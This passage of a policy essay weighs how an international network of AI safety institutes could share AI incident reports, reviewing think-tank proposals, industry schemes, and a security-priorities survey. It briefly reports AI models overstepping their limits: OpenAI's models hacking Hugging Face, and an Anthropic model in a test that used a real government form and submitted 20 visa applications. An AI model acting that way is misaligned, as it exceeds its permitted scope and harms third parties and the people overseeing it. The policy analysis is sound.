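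| Category | Information | Thurnherr's reasons |
|---|---|---|
| "No brainers" | Lessons from building an institute; research plans | Others avoid repeating work, at little risk |
| | Standards for evaluations and for managing risk | Members can agree on the evidence while each country decides how much risk to accept |
| | Testing software, such as UK AISI's Inspect | Others can contribute sooner |
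| | Definitions of an AI incident | They prevent misunderstandings and would make an international reporting system easier to set up |
| "Gray area" | Unfinished research on safety and evaluation | It saves effort but may reveal ways to make models more capable |
| | Risk estimates and forecasts of what models will be able to do | They improve foresight but may tempt a criminal to break into a model |
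| | Detailed test methods | More institutes could test for dangerous abilities, but attackers could use the same methods |
| | Test results, shared after a model's release | They build agreement about the risks but may upset the developer |
| "High trust" | Test results, shared before release | They could leak to the developer's competitors or to rival states |
| | Access to unreleased models; model weights, data sets and algorithms | The same |
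| | Reports of cyber incidents at leading AI companies | They could reveal weaknesses that help someone steal a model |

Incident definitions are thus among the safest things to share. Thurnherr accepts that companies' cyber incident reports, which are among the most sensitive, would help other institutes prepare for the misuse of a stolen model. But she thinks the network, as it stood when she wrote, was the wrong place to share them, though less detailed versions might be suitable.

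Her categories don't cover reports that a model itself misbehaved, for example by attacking a third party's server. The omission is understandable because she did the research in the summer of 2024, two years before OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face.

Her two questions still help with such cases. UK AISI's incident of July 2026 involved no new method of attack and few of the developers' secrets, so most of a report on it would belong near the "no brainers". The Hugging Face hack used a previously unknown flaw, so a full account would have been "high trust" information until someone fixed the flaw, but a two-line warning would not have been. An institute would therefore have to classify each part of an incident report separately.

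### What the think tanks wanted

IAPS came closest to proposing that the network handle incidents. It suggested permanent working groups on the network's priorities, such as monitoring AI harms and safety incidents. It also wanted the members to agree in San Francisco on ways to share information, and thought a central body might later serve as a clearing house.

IAPS suggested sharing technical details through secure protocols like those that national financial intelligence units use. Core members, which would need established institutes and strong cybersecurity, would see everything the network shared, while associate members would see only part of it.

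But IAPS advised against sharing developers' most sensitive information across the network, including access to unreleased models. Some members have weaker security than the UK and US, and companies may prefer to choose who learns their secrets, especially since the EU AI Office can regulate them. A working group on incidents might therefore have lacked the evidence it most needed. IAPS took its list of low-risk information from a draft of Thurnherr's paper, so their agreement on that list isn't independent.

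CSIS advised the members to do a few projects well, publish a clear statement of goals and meet about every six months, but it did not propose a scheme for sharing incident information. It warned that the law might prevent members from sharing sensitive information about models. Meetings every six months are frequent enough for comparing test methods, but a warning about an active agent may be useless within days.

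The most ambitious proposal is *Safer together*, which appeared on the OECD's AI policy website before the San Francisco meeting. In it, The Future Society, a nonprofit, argued that the network could provide a "rapid international response mechanism" for AI failures and breaches. Members would need protocols for sharing data, testing models jointly and communicating in an emergency. Some institutes could specialise in incident response.

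The Future Society warned that specialisation would be damaging if a political change led a partner to stop cooperating. The White House's September 2026 request that companies withhold new models from UK AISI shows how quickly that can happen. The nonprofit also suggested that the network help the OECD monitor incidents. It thought that an international organisation could host the network's secretariat, giving members legal protection and neutral ground, but that bureaucracy might slow the response to new risks.

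| Proposal | Source | Taken up by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| A statement of goals | CSIS | Yes, in November 2024 |
| Joint work on evaluation | IAPS, CSIS, *Safer together* | Yes |
| A secretariat | IAPS, *Safer together* | Partly: the UK is the network's coordinator |
| A shared definition of an incident | Thurnherr, IAPS | No public record |
| A working group on incidents | IAPS | No public record |
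| A clearing house and secure protocols | IAPS | No public record |
| A rapid response mechanism | *Safer together* | No public record |

The members have been most willing to share what Thurnherr called "no brainers". At their July 2026 meeting in Seoul, they showed one another evaluation tools such as the new Engineering Playbook from the UK's AI Security Institute, according to the institute. The exception is the definition of an incident, which they have been less willing to share even though it would reveal nobody's secrets and the OECD had already drafted one.

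#### Newer proposals

None of the 2024 proposals specifies how quickly a network member should tell the others about an incident. The proposed Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), an industry scheme from August 2026 that the Linux Foundation published for comment, does include deadlines. Cybersecurity Dive reported that SAFE members would have four business days to report an incident to the exchange, 72 hours to tell customers about a credible exposure of data, and 30 days to publish a preliminary report.

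Governments would be only "non-controlling observers" in SAFE. CircleID's *SAFE for Whom*, a pilot's critique of the scheme, contrasts it with the system through which American pilots report their mistakes. The pilot argues that this system works because the reports go to NASA, a public body that neither regulates airlines nor competes with them. Most of the network's institutes are likewise public bodies that neither regulate AI companies nor compete with them, so they could be better suited to receiving incident reports than an exchange run by companies.

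The proposal closest to an incident exchange came from a member's government. EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026) reports that Lawrence Wong, Singapore's prime minister, proposed it on 28 October at an online leaders' meeting hosted by Finland and Norway. Governments, businesses and other users of AI would report serious failures, including those that harmed nobody. Interested countries would first agree on categories of incident and on what details to record, then look for secure ways to exchange reports.

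The hosts announced expert talks but gave no timetable and did not say that anyone had accepted the pilot. Norway isn't in the network, and Finland is represented only through the EU, so the exchange could well develop outside the network. Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* records a similar idea, an international centre for responding to incidents, from India's 2026 AI summit.

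### Sharing, reporting and responding

"Incident sharing" can refer to several different activities. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, separates them in the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026):

- *Information sharing* is a continuing, mostly voluntary exchange in all directions, meant to prevent harm.
- *Incident reporting* is a formal notice to an authority after a defined event, usually because a law requires it.
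- *Incident response* is the urgent work of containing an incident and repairing the damage, which the developer usually leads.

Participants at a NIST workshop heard the same distinctions two days after the brief came out. The slides, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), appear to be the Forum's presentation, so they aren't independent support, but they show that the US center's parent agency was familiar with the argument.

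Information sharing suits the network best. Its members cooperate voluntarily, already exchange logs and methods, and have no power over one another. Formal reporting needs an authority that can receive legal notices, and IAPS described the network as a gathering of separate bodies rather than a single body. The EU AI Office can receive such notices, but it does so as part of the European Commission, not as a network member.

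Incident response would be harder still, because it requires people on call and access to the developer's systems. Other institutes could help by reproducing a failure or checking whether other models share it. But The Future Society's rapid response mechanism would depend on capacity that a network of small research bodies is least likely to have. The Forum also warns that a system for receiving reports doesn't create the ability to act on them.

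The Forum would leave near misses to voluntary channels, because a broad duty to report could make serious cases harder to spot and discourage early warnings. By contrast, GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief, recommends requiring developers to report near misses, as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use. GovAI notes that, according to California officials, even the Hugging Face hack did not meet the state's reporting threshold.

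The Forum's members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, which would have to file these reports, so they have an interest in narrow rules. Their argument about discouraging candour is still plausible, especially for the network, because one of its members is a regulator.

The Forum has some experience of sharing. Six companies signed an agreement in March 2025 to exchange information on vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. Recipients may use the information only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving safeguards or preparing for incidents. The Forum says the exchange has produced concrete improvements, but its brief gives no examples. The agreement has no separate category for incident reports.

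### How highly do security experts rank incident sharing?

A July 2026 survey seems to show strong support for sharing. *AI Security Priorities*, by Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, ranked "information and incident sharing" second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness among possible AI security projects.

The researchers, mainly from the security company Irregular and the think tank RAND, began with five interviews, which helped them draw up 60 possible projects. They then held a workshop with 14 people: seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society. The participants added ideas and rated each project's importance from 1 to 5. Seven other experts estimated the effort each project would take, and the researchers counted existing work on it. They calculated cost-effectiveness as

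importance ÷ (effort × (existing efforts + 1)).

The second place is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers merged three projects after the scoring:

| Project | Importance score | Cost-effectiveness score |
|---|---|---|
| Governments give AI companies intelligence about threats | 46.75 | 0.14 |
| A new body or system shares information across industry and government | 37.89 | 0.08 |
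| Experts write protocols for sharing AI security incidents | 32.50 | 0.59 |

The first project, in which governments warn companies about threats such as spies, ranked second for importance. A body for sharing information ranked seventh. None of the projects concerned sharing between AI institutes in different countries.

The scale also exaggerates small differences. The researchers converted a rating of 4 into 10 points and a rating of 5 into 100. If all 14 participants rated a project, one person changing a 4 to a 5 would raise its average by more than six points. Only nine points separated second place from seventh. The researchers also recruited participants through their own professional networks, and Irregular discloses that it could benefit financially from several of the recommendations.

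The cost-effectiveness scores are more useful for the network. Writing protocols scored about seven times as high as building a new organisation, though participants thought protocols were less important. This supports starting with a common form and rules for handling reports, as Wong suggested, and leaving IAPS's clearing house for later.

### Would the proposals work?

Members can share incident reports only if they have them, are allowed to pass them on and trust the recipients. They also need a secure channel and a named person at each institute to receive the reports.

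The 2024 proposals dealt mainly with how the institutes should use information they already had. But most members receive few incident reports, and new American reports may not go to the US center. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a test in which an Anthropic model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form online and eventually submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. Anthropic reported this to the government. The White House's AI task force later asked Emil Michael, a senior defence official, to design a process for companies to report incidents.

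Wong's pilot would reduce this dependence on developers because it would also collect reports from users. Government departments and businesses in Kenya and Australia use AI, so both governments could contribute reports without testing unreleased models.

The pilot would also avoid some of the legal limits on sharing. An institute may need a developer's consent to reveal what it found in a confidential test, but a ministry can more easily describe a failure in its own systems, unless its contract with the supplier forbids disclosure. GovAI's recommendation that lessons reach the whole industry would help with incidents inside AI companies, since a company that has prepared an account of an incident for its competitors has less reason to keep it from foreign governments.

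Trust is harder to arrange by contract. IAPS's tiers would protect sensitive details but might exclude the members that most need help. A short alert requires less trust than a full report. According to Associated Press' *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China, Bessent Says* (2026), the US proposed in September that it and China set up a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. If the US is willing to discuss alerts with a rival, it should be able to accept a similar alert to Japan or Canada.

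The channel and the contact would be the easiest to provide, though no public record shows that the network has either. The Forum warns that information may not reach the people who need it if nobody is responsible for receiving it. The contact must also answer, and *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Logogram, recounts how China left a military hotline with the US unused during Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022 and the balloon incident of 2023. Network members are less likely to ignore one another on purpose, but a small institute may have nobody on duty at the weekend.

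A working group could therefore start now by agreeing on definitions, a short form and a list of contacts. A clearing house would have little to distribute until the network's members receive more reports, and a rapid response service would need staff that most of them don't have.

### Three objections

Sharing incident reports with more recipients makes a leak more likely, and a collection of reports would attract spies. Gekker and colleagues acknowledge these risks and recommend securing the sharing system strongly, setting different levels of access and removing sensitive details. Thurnherr's suggestion to share less detailed reports is simpler, because a short warning is of little use to an attacker.

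Developers might also stop trusting an institute that passes on what they tell it. But *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda from an international meeting of scientists, argues that competitors can share some safety information without losing much of their advantage, as Boeing and Airbus do. The Forum's agreement is better evidence, because in it AI companies agreed to share information with direct competitors.

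But those companies chose the recipients and the rules, and none of the recipients can fine them. The network could copy the Forum's limits on use, and GovAI recommends trying "safe harbor" arrangements to encourage early, candid reports. It isn't clear that the EU AI Office could promise to ignore evidence of a violation, so some warnings might have to exclude the Office or omit the developer's name.

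The remaining objection is that the network would duplicate the work of cyber agencies, which already have secure channels and staff on duty. Gekker and colleagues reply that existing channels aren't designed to collect AI-specific incidents consistently, remove the sensitive details and pass on the lessons. Few people understand both machine learning and cybersecurity, and a lesson may be out of date within months. Gekker and colleagues suggest a dedicated organisation for AI security, aligned with established cybersecurity practices and standards to reduce duplication.

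The cyber agencies should stay in charge of incidents involving a stolen password or a flaw in ordinary software, where a second channel would mostly add delay. The case for the network is stronger when the model itself misbehaves, because the institutes' staff know how to test other models for the same behaviour.
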